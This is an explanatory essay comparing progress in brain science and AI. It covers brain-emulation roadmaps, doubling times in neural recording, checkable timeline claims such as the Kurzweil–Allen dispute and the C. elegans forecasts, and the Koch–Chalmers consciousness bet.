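# Comparing progress in brain science and artificial intelligence: measures, trends and tests of timeline claims

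## Brain science, AI and the question of which is moving faster

Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of computer systems that do things for which people use their intelligence. People who try to predict when machine intelligence will arrive often compare the two fields. A typical claim is that AI is progressing faster than neuroscience, so machine intelligence will come before a working copy of a brain. A related claim is that scientists understand the brain too poorly for some goal to be near. It is rarely clear what measurements would confirm or refute either claim, even though both sound like plain statements about scientific progress.

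### Why people compare the two fields

A brain is a network of neurons, cells that carry electrical signals and pass them to one another at junctions called synapses. AI researchers adopted a simplified version of this arrangement decades ago. An artificial neural network consists of simple units with adjustable connections between them, and the large language models behind today's chatbots are networks of this kind. Some people expect AI to borrow more from the brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) sorts the routes to human-level AI into three: systems built from the ground up, systems that loosely follow the principles of the human brain, and whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, suggested in May 2026 that the brain's low energy use could guide the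 design of AI models that need less power.

AI also helps brain science. The software that traces neurons through stacks of microscope images is AI, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) credits it, along with faster microscopes, for a steep fall in the cost of mapping a neuron. The two fields therefore don't progress independently, since advances in AI can speed up brain mapping.

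People speak of a race between brain science and AI because of emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in enough detail to write a software copy that, on suitable hardware, behaves much as the original did. If that worked, it would produce a humanlike machine mind without anyone having first worked out how to design one. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that emulation was a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

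The brain also shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, since evolution produced it, but it is much harder to infer how much effort building it should take. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes one attempt to estimate this from the computing needed to replay evolution until intelligence appears. A quick calculation puts that much computing out of reach for a century, though a cleverer search might need far less. Bostrom warns that anyone who asks how likely evolution was to produce intelligence lives on a planet where it did, so the single success on Earth may be weak evidence about the odds. Grace notes that philosophers still dispute this reasoning.

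### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their report after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what an emulation would require. People in the field still measure their work against it.

Much of it depends on the distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behavior, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Formally, a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f under a pairing of the two systems'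 states. Brains are very probably chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge, so no model could pass this test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

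The roadmap divides the work into three capabilities:

- **Scanning** means preserving a brain, cutting it into manageable pieces and imaging all of it at a resolution that shows the smallest parts that matter.
- **Translation** means turning the images into a model: tracing each cell, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating how strongly each part acts on the others.
- **Simulation** means running the model, which takes memory, processing power and some simulated body and surroundings for the brain to control.

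How fine the scan has to be depends on which details matter, and in 2008 nobody knew. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought a model would need at least each neuron's connections and electrical pulses, and at most also the concentrations of chemicals in different parts of each cell. They put the necessary resolution at 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which details matter as an open question. They also list recording living brains as a separate core capability, because much of a neuron's behaviour can't be determined from images of dead tissue.

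The roadmap replies directly to people who say that the brain is too poorly understood to emulate. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of brain is organised from knowing why it is organised that way. They argue that an emulation needs mostly the first kind of knowledge, which consists of a complete inventory of parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They concede that some understanding of function is also necessary to decide which data to collect and how to test the result.

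A worm biologist could fairly find the reply only half convincing. Researchers published the full wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed electrical measurements of its neurons, which are small and awkward to study. *Neuroscience under a quantitative progress studies perspective*, a project proposal from 2022, gives the unknown strengths of the worm's connections as a main reason why a long-running attempt to emulate it had not succeeded. Researchers lacked knowledge about the parts, as the roadmap's argument would predict, but that still held up the work for decades.

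### Finding something to count

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation had a great advantage over AI as a subject for forecasting because its goal was well defined, whereas AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". The position has since partly reversed. AI researchers now have many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let them compare systems over time. Zanichelli and colleagues say that emulation lacks standard criteria for evaluation.

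In 2014, Grace suggested that readers might take on a project to measure relevant progress in neuroscience, so that someone could extrapolate the trends to brain-inspired AI. She added that "finding good metrics seems to be hard here", and gave microscopy as an example. Some microscopes could already show single atoms, far finer detail than an emulation would need. A chart of resolution would therefore have missed the remaining obstacle, which was throughput, the amount of tissue a laboratory can image in a given time.

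The 2022 proposal was to do something similar on a larger scale, using a spreadsheet that would list the data needed, the cost and the rate of improvement for each level of the brain, from proteins upwards. Its author also expected problems, because progress often comes in jumps and a breakthrough may come from combining two methods whose separate trend lines would not predict it.

Two quantities nevertheless recur whenever people try to track brain science. The first, from neural recording, is the number of living neurons whose activity researchers can measure at once, either electrically with electrodes or optically with fluorescent indicators. The second is the size of the largest connectome (a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them). Both are measures of accomplishment, meaning how much of something a field can do at a given time.

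The usual measure of how fast such a number grows is its doubling time, the time it takes to double when growing at a steady rate. If a quantity grows by a factor R over a period t, its doubling time is t divided by log₂ R. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings, which combines the number of neurons with how often each is sampled, rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so the doubling time over those seventeen years was about 2.6 years.

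Quantities that keep doubling soon become too large for an ordinary chart, so people plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Brain sizes show why such a scale is useful. Of the counts below, the worm's comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, the fruit fly's from FlyWire, and the other two from the Allen Institute. FlyWire is a project whose volunteers and specialists checked the map of a female fly's brain.

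| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the row above | Doublings from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | | |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 460 | 8.9 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 | 9.0 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,230 | 10.3 |

If a linear chart of neuron counts showed the human as a bar one metre high, the mouse's bar would be less than a millimetre high and the fly's would be invisible. On a logarithmic scale, the worm, fly, mouse and human are spaced almost evenly. A technique that could handle a worm today and doubled its reach every year would get to the fly in nine years and the human in twenty-eight, with half the human brain's neurons added in the final year.

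Neuron counts are only a proxy for how hard a brain is to map. Mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than a fly's, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that checking the computer's tracing of them is still a serious bottleneck. A mouse brain is therefore probably more than 500 times as hard to map as a fly's.

### Where each field stands

The largest connectome of a whole brain, published in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that it contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The neuron count is higher than in the table because it includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in living mice, between 1 and 2 percent of the neurons in a mouse's brain. As of 2025, nobody had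 simultaneously recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution, even in the worm, which has only 302. Computer models built from connectomes reproduce particular behaviours of worms and flies but fall well short of emulation.

AI systems, meanwhile, have moved from short exercises to long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the system completes such tasks half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

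### Achievement, rate and distance

The opening claim conflates how much each field has achieved, how fast it is advancing and how far away the goal is, so rapid improvement in AI is not enough to settle it.

Achievement is the easiest of these to establish because it is on record. But the two fields record it in different units, and neurons mapped cannot be converted into hours of programming.

Rates seem more comparable because doubling times are always in months or years, but a doubling represents more progress on some measures than on others. Recording twice as many neurons may bring an emulation hardly any closer if the missing piece is the strength of the synapses. Rates also change. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, at least in areas concerned with probability, without noticeable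 acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, but the pace did not hold.

Hanson's percentage also required knowing how far away the goal was, and most claims of this kind are weakest on that point. The Human Brain Project is an example from neuroscience. It was a ten-year European programme that began with about a billion euros and aimed to simulate rodent and human brains. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, recalls that its first leader, Henry Markram, had told an audience in 2009 that a hologram of an emulated brain might appear before them in ten years. No emulation was produced, but over the same period other groups delivered the brain atlases they had planned, and tools for collecting data did far better than the simulations. Neuroscience was progressing at a good rate even though one of its best-funded projects had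 misjudged how far it had to go.

A field can progress faster and still reach its goal later. Suppose one field doubles its measure every year and needs twenty more doublings, while another doubles every three years and needs four. The first finishes in twenty years and the second in twelve. Faster progress in AI therefore doesn't show that AI will arrive first unless we also know how many doublings each field has left. For brain emulation, that number depends on how much biological detail a working copy of a brain must include.

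## What makes a claim about timelines checkable

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disagreed with the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil about how soon machines would overtake people. Much of the dispute was about how fast brain science was advancing. A lot of relevant evidence has appeared in the fifteen years since, but it has settled little, mostly because of how the two sides worded their claims.

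### The complexity brake

Kurzweil expects a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence exceeds human abilities and changes life beyond recognition. Allen and Greaves answered him in the *MIT Technology Review* essay "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they thought his schedule would need "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain, and they saw no sign of one. They wrote that breakthroughs in neuroscience come irregularly and do not arrive when people predict them.

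They also thought the work gets harder as it goes on, an effect they called the complexity brake. As scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them applying this to the brain, where researchers find more variation between neurons the closer they look.

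AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, has broken both arguments into premises. The table summarizes these premises and marks those that refer to something a third party could look up.

| Whose premise | Premise | Measured quantity | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware | None | None | None |
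| Allen and Greaves | The software has to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch | None | "Detailed", undefined | None |
| Allen and Greaves | Brain science will not reach that understanding in time | None | "Detailed", undefined | 2045 |
| Allen and Greaves | Nobody will duplicate a brain in time, because researchers know too little about how its parts behave | None | None | 2045 |
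| Allen and Greaves | AI researchers will not build an equivalent in time, because the brake slows them too | None | None | 2045 |
| Kurzweil | Computers get exponentially faster and cheaper | Speed and cost | A brain's worth of computing | Before 2045 |
| Kurzweil | Understanding of the brain also grows exponentially | None | Enough to write the software, undefined | None |
| Kurzweil | The software will be ready about when the hardware is | None | None | 2045 |

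Only the premise about hardware has an entry in every column, and the two sides did not disagree about hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that Kurzweil expects software to develop fast "in some sense", without comparing its speed to the hardware's or measuring it in years. Kurzweil replied to the essay in the same magazine, arguing that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. That argument concerns how much there is to discover and does not give the rate of discovery.

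Kurzweil's best-known number also can't be checked. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress instead of 100, but nobody has a way of measuring how many "years of progress" took place between 2000 and 2026. One way to get such a figure is to assume that the rate of progress doubles every decade and count each decade at its final rate, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

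Allen and Greaves's argument has a similar gap. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* objects that slow progress and a long way to go do not together imply that a field will miss a particular date. Suppose that brain science covers 20 percent of the total distance to an adequate understanding in the decade after 2011, and that the complexity brake makes each decade's advance a fifth smaller than the one before. If the field was already halfway there in 2011, it arrives in about 2042, before Kurzweil's date of 2045. If it was a tenth of the way there, it arrives in about 2114. Whether Allen and Greaves are right about 2045 therefore depends on the starting point, which they never estimated.

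### Evidence that suits everybody

The same finding can support both sides of a disagreement about timelines. Discovering a new type of brain cell adds to human knowledge, as Kurzweil would expect, but it also shows that the brain is more complicated than people thought, as Allen and Greaves would expect. Either side could also cite the male fly's connectome, which is hundreds of times larger than the worm's but which nobody can turn into a working emulation.

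Recent AI is harder to count as equal support for both sides. Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Developers without that understanding have since built language models that can complete programming tasks which take skilled people many hours. This makes the essay's pessimism about AI research hard to defend. But its defenders can still say that no singularity has happened, and that the software that starts one may need the missing science. Kurzweil's supporters have had to hedge too, as The New Republic did by adding "Sort Of" to the end of its headline *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*.

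A graph would not have settled the question in 2011. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader said that the beginning of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a straight line. Another said that a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, is even harder to recognise before it slows. The second reader was right about the mathematics. A logistic curve stays within 5 percent of the matching exponential until it reaches a twentieth of its ceiling, and few measurements of scientific progress are accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

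### Four faults

The dispute has at least four faults that stop anyone from checking it, and they turn up in many other claims about timelines.

Allen and Greaves required a "detailed" understanding of the brain, and Kurzweil required enough understanding to write the software. Neither side defined its standard precisely enough for a neuroscientist to say what result would meet it.

The claims about brain science also have no dates of their own before 2045, so a believer and a sceptic can both wait another nineteen years without conceding anything. A 2009 post on the economics site Econlib had already raised this problem. Its author wrote that people could fail to reverse-engineer the brain for a thousand years and somebody could still say it was possible. He offered to bet against any engineers who would set milestones and put money on when they would reach them.

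A timeline claim is also hard to check when it gives no probability. "Unlikely by 2045" could mean a 30 percent chance or a 1 percent chance. If human-level AI arrived in 2044, that would hardly discredit a forecaster who meant 30 percent, but it would count heavily against one who meant 1 percent.

Finally, neither side stated the conditions under which its forecast was supposed to hold. Progress in neuroscience depends on money, so a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can say the money never came. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker explanation if the forecaster never mentioned money beforehand.

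Forecasters fix the definition and the date by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has happened. Good criteria describe the event, set a deadline, name the person or publication whose judgement counts and specify how to treat borderline results. Forecasters also have to state probabilities and conditions separately. One scientist's forecasts about a worm show how much of this work people are willing to do.

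### A worm by 2014

In *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elgans* (2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the programmer Jeff Kaufman reviewed attempts to simulate the roundworm's nervous system. He found three projects that had tried to build a complete simulation. None had made much progress, and all had filled gaps in the data with guesswork. He concluded that emulating a human brain was probably "hundreds of years" away.

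When a reader asked about that phrase, Kaufman explained how he arrived at it. Researchers had already spent 25 years on the worm, and he assumed they would need another 10. He guessed that the worm needed about a hundredth of the discovery and innovation that a human would, and that early success might attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold. That gives (100 ÷ 10) × (25 + 10) = 350 years. He said the estimate had very wide error bars.

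The figure isn't very believable, but the discussion improved as soon as he gave it, because other readers could see that it depended heavily on the factor of 100. One of them compared the problem to the Human Genome Project and said that most of the work there went into developing methods that made the rest quick. Kaufman answered that methods for worms would not carry over well to people. Worms are transparent and thin, have few neural inputs and outputs, and don't learn very much. He agreed that this was not strong evidence and said he would like a better estimate.

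David Dalrymple, who was working on the worm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was much more optimistic in the same discussion. He thought that earlier projects had relied too heavily on the connectome, which he compared to a circuit diagram with the component symbols removed. He planned to stimulate individual neurons in living worms with light, thousands of times, and record how the rest of the network responded. He expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020.

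The writer Gwern asked how to turn this into a forecast he could register on PredictionBook, a website where people recorded predictions and their probabilities. Dalrymple replied that he was 76 percent confident that "a complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system" would exist on 8 June 2014, and 99.8 percent confident that it would on 1 January 2020.

These statements give a date and a probability, which makes them far better than anything in the exchange between Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil, but they do not define success. Gwern asked how anyone would judge whether a simulation was "complete" or "functional", and imagined a model that seemed complete except that it failed to produce one pattern of waves. The words are ambiguous. OpenWorm, for example, had just published a structural model that was complete in the sense that it included all 302 neurons, but it did not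 yet include how they behaved.

Dalrymple declined to settle the question. He said that the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, typically needs a few months to turn even a fairly clear goal into an objective judging procedure. Strangers competing for money need such a procedure, but he was working for himself and already had a test, "does it feel satisfying to me?" He also saw little point in formalising the forecast for futurists, since it was probably an example of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

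It was a reasonable way to run a research project, but as a forecast it leaves everyone else depending on Dalrymple's feelings in 2020. He also attached 99.8 percent to a statement he suspected was the product of a well-known bias, which is odd. One reader said that the remaining 0.2 percent barely left room for a disaster that stopped all science. Dalrymple replied that he gave 0.04 percent to some disruption of that kind and 0.16 percent to the worm being so hard that it took eight years. Another reader asked to bet with him at those odds, which would have had Dalrymple risking $499 to win $1.

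By 2021 there was still no working simulation of the worm *C. elegans*. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) reports that Dalrymple left his project in 2012, and that in 2015 OpenWorm's coordinator estimated his own project was 20 to 30 percent of the way there. The main scientific obstacle was still that the strengths of the worm's neural connections were unknown. But Dalrymple said he would not have had to cancel when he did if he had had a million dollars of initial funding.

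Dalrymple could have made the forecast conditional by giving a 76 percent chance by June 2014 if the project received a million dollars by some earlier date. The lack of money would then have cancelled the forecast instead of making it wrong. But people learn nothing about the science from a cancelled forecast, and a forecaster who adds enough conditions will never be wrong. Since Dalrymple stated no condition, his forecasts count as misses, and nobody knows whether the million dollars would have made them correct.

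Kaufman eventually proposed a better test in a 2014 update, which the later post quotes. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and another group to respond in the opposite way, then scan and simulate both groups. The simulated worms should respond as the living ones did, and they should also be able to learn. Resolution criteria based on this test would need more details, such as how many worms to use and how many errors to allow. With ten worms, a simulation that guessed would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

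### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Forecasters mostly use two of them. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- The **Brier score** is (p − o)², the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1.
- The **logarithmic score**, or log loss, is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. It starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

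Under both the Brier score and log loss, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q but states p. Their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Expected log loss is also lowest when p equals q.

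The next table shows scores for Dalrymple's forecasts and for one by a sceptical reader in the same discussion, assuming that neither event happened. The reader thought first-year doctoral students were generally wildly optimistic and gave a 90 percent chance that nobody would have emulated the worm by 2015.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Came true? | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
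| Dalrymple: simulation by June 2014 | 76% | No | 0.58 | 1.43 |
| Dalrymple: simulation by January 2020 | 99.8% | No | 0.996 | 6.21 |
| Sceptical reader: no emulation by 2015 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | Either | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Dalrymple would have scored better on both questions had he said 50 percent. His second forecast scored worse than his first under both rules, but by different amounts. Its Brier score is less than twice as large, because a Brier score cannot exceed 1, while its log loss is more than four times as large. Had he said 90 percent for 2020 instead of 99.8, his log loss would have been 2.30 instead of 6.21. Going from 90 to 99.8 percent could have lowered his log loss by about 0.10 if the simulation had appeared, but raised it by 3.91 when it did not. A reader had suggested subtracting 10 to 15 percentage points from technological predictions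 to allow for the planning fallacy. Subtracting 15 would have cut the log loss on the 2020 forecast to 1.88.

The two results overlap, so they should not be counted as two separate failures. A simulation that did not exist in 2020 almost certainly did not exist in 2014 either, so the later miss includes the earlier one. Dalrymple's numbers implied a 24 percent chance that the 2014 deadline would pass without a simulation and, if it did, a 99.2 percent chance that one would appear before 2020. The log loss is 1.43 for missing in 2014 and 4.79 for then missing again. Apart from rounding, these add up to the 6.21 in the table for the 2020 miss.

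One miss at 76 percent is weak evidence that a forecaster is overconfident, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose stated probabilities match how often the forecasts come true, misses about one in four at that level. At 99.8 percent, a calibrated forecaster should miss only one in 500. An onlooker might start out 95 percent sure that Dalrymple's near-certain forecasts were as reliable as he said, and give the other 5 percent to the possibility that they failed three times in ten. After one miss, the onlooker should be about 89 percent sure that they fail three times in ten.

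So the worm forecasts are good evidence that Dalrymple was overconfident about his project in 2011. They are poor evidence about whether emulating a worm is possible, or about his judgement in general, which would take dozens of forecasts on unrelated questions to assess. A scientist with the same data who had put the chance of success at 20 percent would have scored quite well.

The record-keeping was imperfect even for this small case. The 2021 post says nobody had entered the forecasts on PredictionBook, but the original discussion links to both entries and includes a later comment that the site's users had judged them wrong.

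### A case of wine

A forecast with vaguer terms and no stated probabilities was settled more cleanly. In Bremen in June 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He meant a neural correlate, the minimal brain activity that is sufficient for a particular experience, such as seeing red.

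Twenty years after their bet, neither Koch nor Chalmers could remember its exact terms. The journalist Per Snaprud reports in New Scientist (2018) that he found them on a cassette of an interview he recorded with Chalmers the day after the bet. Koch had to produce "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", and Chalmers thought they had agreed on fewer than ten properties. An intrinsic property belongs to the neuron itself, such as its firing pattern or which genes are active in it.

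By 2018 Koch favoured a theory that did not fit these terms well. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters expect to find the relevant network in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex. Koch suggested that the connections among neurons there could count as intrinsic properties of those neurons. Chalmers replied that the connections were a property of the network rather than of specific neurons, and he doubted whether the hot zone was a small set of neurons. Koch conceded that a special property inside particular neurons was unlikely, but argued that genes shape connections, which makes the two kinds of property harder to separate.

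The bet between Koch and Chalmers is less informative as a forecast than Dalrymple's numbers. If the stakes were equal and both men were serious, it shows only that Koch put the chance above one half and Chalmers put it below. But the bet did have a deadline, and Chalmers had a reason to remember it.

The evidence presented on the night came from an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and commit in advance to what each theory predicts. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan and was published four months before the deadline. The plan tested integrated information theory against global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely,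 with the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain playing a central part. Koch and Chalmers both co-wrote the plan, but researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data.

The full results appeared two years after the bet ended, when Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported on 256 people. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in some participants' brains and magnetic fields in others, and recorded directly from electrodes in 34 patients with epilepsy. Both theories had to pass tests with criteria fixed beforehand:

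- **Where the content is.** A computer should be able to tell from activity in the relevant area what kind of image a person was seeing and which way it faced. The back of the brain revealed both. The prefrontal cortex revealed whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but almost nothing about orientation, which was a problem for the workspace theory.
- **How long it lasts.** Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back for as long as the image stayed visible, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it. The workspace theory predicted a burst at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished. None of 655 electrodes showed this pattern in the planned analysis.
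- **Which areas work together.** Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronisation within the back of the brain, and the researchers did not find it. The workspace theory's predicted link between front and back was missing on the agreed measure but appeared on another measure that the researchers tried as an exploration.

So each theory failed at least one test that its own supporters had accepted as important. The researchers refused to declare a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

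Koch and Chalmers settled the bet at a conference in New York in June 2023, on the same evening that researchers presented the first results. According to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, the two men had agreed that the evidence for a neural signature must be "clear". Chalmers said that it clearly was not, and Koch agreed and fetched the wine. Koch then offered the same bet for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted.

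The experiments had not tested the terms on the cassette. Neither theory was about a small set of special neurons, and Ferrante and colleagues state that they were trying to challenge two theories "rather than to discover the neural correlates of consciousness". The results did show that the leading candidates were still in dispute, which was enough to settle the bet under a criterion like "clear". Vague terms did no harm in this case because the outcome fell far short of the criterion and the loser accepted it graciously. If one theory had passed every test, the 2018 argument over what counts as an intrinsic property would have started again, and who won the wine would have depended on it.

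The scientific dispute went on as before. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* (2023), argued that the experiments left the core claims of both theories untested. They tested predictions about where and when activity should occur, which a theorist can revise while keeping the central idea. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* expresses doubt that the method can eliminate theories at a useful speed, since there are more than two dozen and each project takes years and costs millions. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have planned further tests of the same two theories in monkeys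 and mice. Koch is again a co-author.

### What exact wording leaves out

A critic could say that such precision replaces an interesting question with a dull one. People wanted to know whether science would find the basis of consciousness in the brain, but the recorded terms covered fewer than ten intrinsic properties of a small set of neurons. If researchers had established beyond doubt in 2020 that consciousness depends on a certain pattern of connections across the whole cortex, Koch would have been right about what mattered but could still have lost the bet because of its wording. Dalrymple's private standard is attractive for the same reason. He knew what he was trying to build, and any checklist that strangers could apply would have been a proxy that a clever but uninteresting program might satisfy.

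The objection is a good one against relying on a single precise question, but it is weaker against using several, because even imperfect questions can set lower and upper bounds on the probability of a vague claim. For example, V could be the vague claim that someone has emulated a worm. If a strict, precise claim S implies V, and V implies a lenient, precise claim L, then P(S) ≤ P(V) ≤ P(L).

For the worm, L might be that a simulation containing all 302 neurons makes a virtual body crawl, and S might be that simulations of individually trained worms pass Kaufman's test and then learn something new. A forecaster who gives L a 60 percent chance by 2035 and S a 10 percent chance has put the chance of emulation between 10 and 60 percent without having to define the word. Someone has emulated a worm if both come true by the deadline, and nobody has if neither does. If only L comes true, people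 can still argue about whether the result counts as emulation, but they will agree on what the simulation can do.

Bracketing works only if people accept the logical links between the questions, and the consciousness experiments show that this can be hard when results conflict. Ferrante and colleagues had agreed on the predictions but had no formula for combining them across three recording methods. They used a lenient rule, under which success on any one of several features avoided a failure, and called for a formal way to weigh the evidence. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from a later collaboration, sets out a plan to do this with a Bayesian comparison of how probable each theory made the observed results. It would help if theorists followed Seth's suggestion and stated beforehand how confident they are in each prediction and how central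 it is to their theory. A failed prediction would then count much more against a theorist who had called it central and been 95 percent sure of it than against one who had called it a side issue and given it 60 percent.

Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, the claim that understanding the brain is getting harder, could be made checkable in the same way. It would become a set of dated questions about things neuroscientists measure, such as the cost of mapping a neuron or how much of a worm's neural activity a model can predict. The cost might keep falling while the predictions stay poor. In that case the brake would apply to only one of these parts of brain science, which is a more useful answer than either side could give in 2011.

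## What counts as accomplishment in brain science

Neuroscientists have measured some of their achievements for decades. The easiest to measure is the number of neurons a laboratory can record at once. Recording speed, the cost of wiring diagrams and the accuracy of computer models take more work to measure. Nobody has a good way to measure how well scientists understand the brain, which is what most people want to know.

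### Neurons recorded at once

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from the previous five decades and noted how many neurons each team had recorded simultaneously. The number had grown roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They predicted from this trend that recordings would reach about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio judges in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that the forecast has largely held, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons.

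The forecast was cautious, because 15 years at that pace is only about two doublings. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) report in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* that electrode counts grew faster than the line predicted. They credit much of the faster growth to Neuropixels probes, silicon needles about as wide as a human hair with roughly 960 recording sites each.

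Even this simple count involves some inference. Each recording site picks up several nearby neurons, and each neuron's signal reaches several sites, so software has to work out how many cells produced the signals, a step called spike sorting. Urai and colleagues say that the field has no agreed way of doing this and that people still have to correct the results by hand. Two laboratories could therefore get different counts from the same recording.

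Urai and colleagues also added optical recordings to the chart. For these, researchers genetically modify neurons so that they glow when active, then film them through a microscope. The number of neurons recorded this way has grown faster than the number recorded with electrodes and has reached about a million in a mouse.

Estimates differ on how fast the number of neurons recorded at once is growing. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a web page that keeps the 2011 survey up to date, gives a doubling time of about 7 years. The neuroscience blog xcorr cites a later update by Stevenson of 6 years and argues from Urai and colleagues' data that the growth rate is increasing.

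| Recordings | Assumption about growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, original survey | Steady | 7.4 years |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's updates | Steady | 6 to 7 years |
| Electrodes, xcorr's first fit | Steady | 4.5 years |
| Electrodes, xcorr's second fit | Accelerating | 3.6 years at the end of the data |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's reply to xcorr | Several models | 4.5 to 5.6 years |
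| Optical, xcorr | Steady | a little under 2 years |

Part of the disagreement is statistical. The usual method fits a line to the logarithms of the counts, which gives a study of ten neurons as much weight as a study of a thousand. For electrodes, xcorr instead used Poisson regression, which assumes that a count expected to be N typically differs from N by about √N. That difference is about half the expected count for a study expected to record 4 neurons, but about 1 percent for one expected to record 10,000. The fitted curve therefore has to pass close to the large recent recordings, which makes growth look faster.

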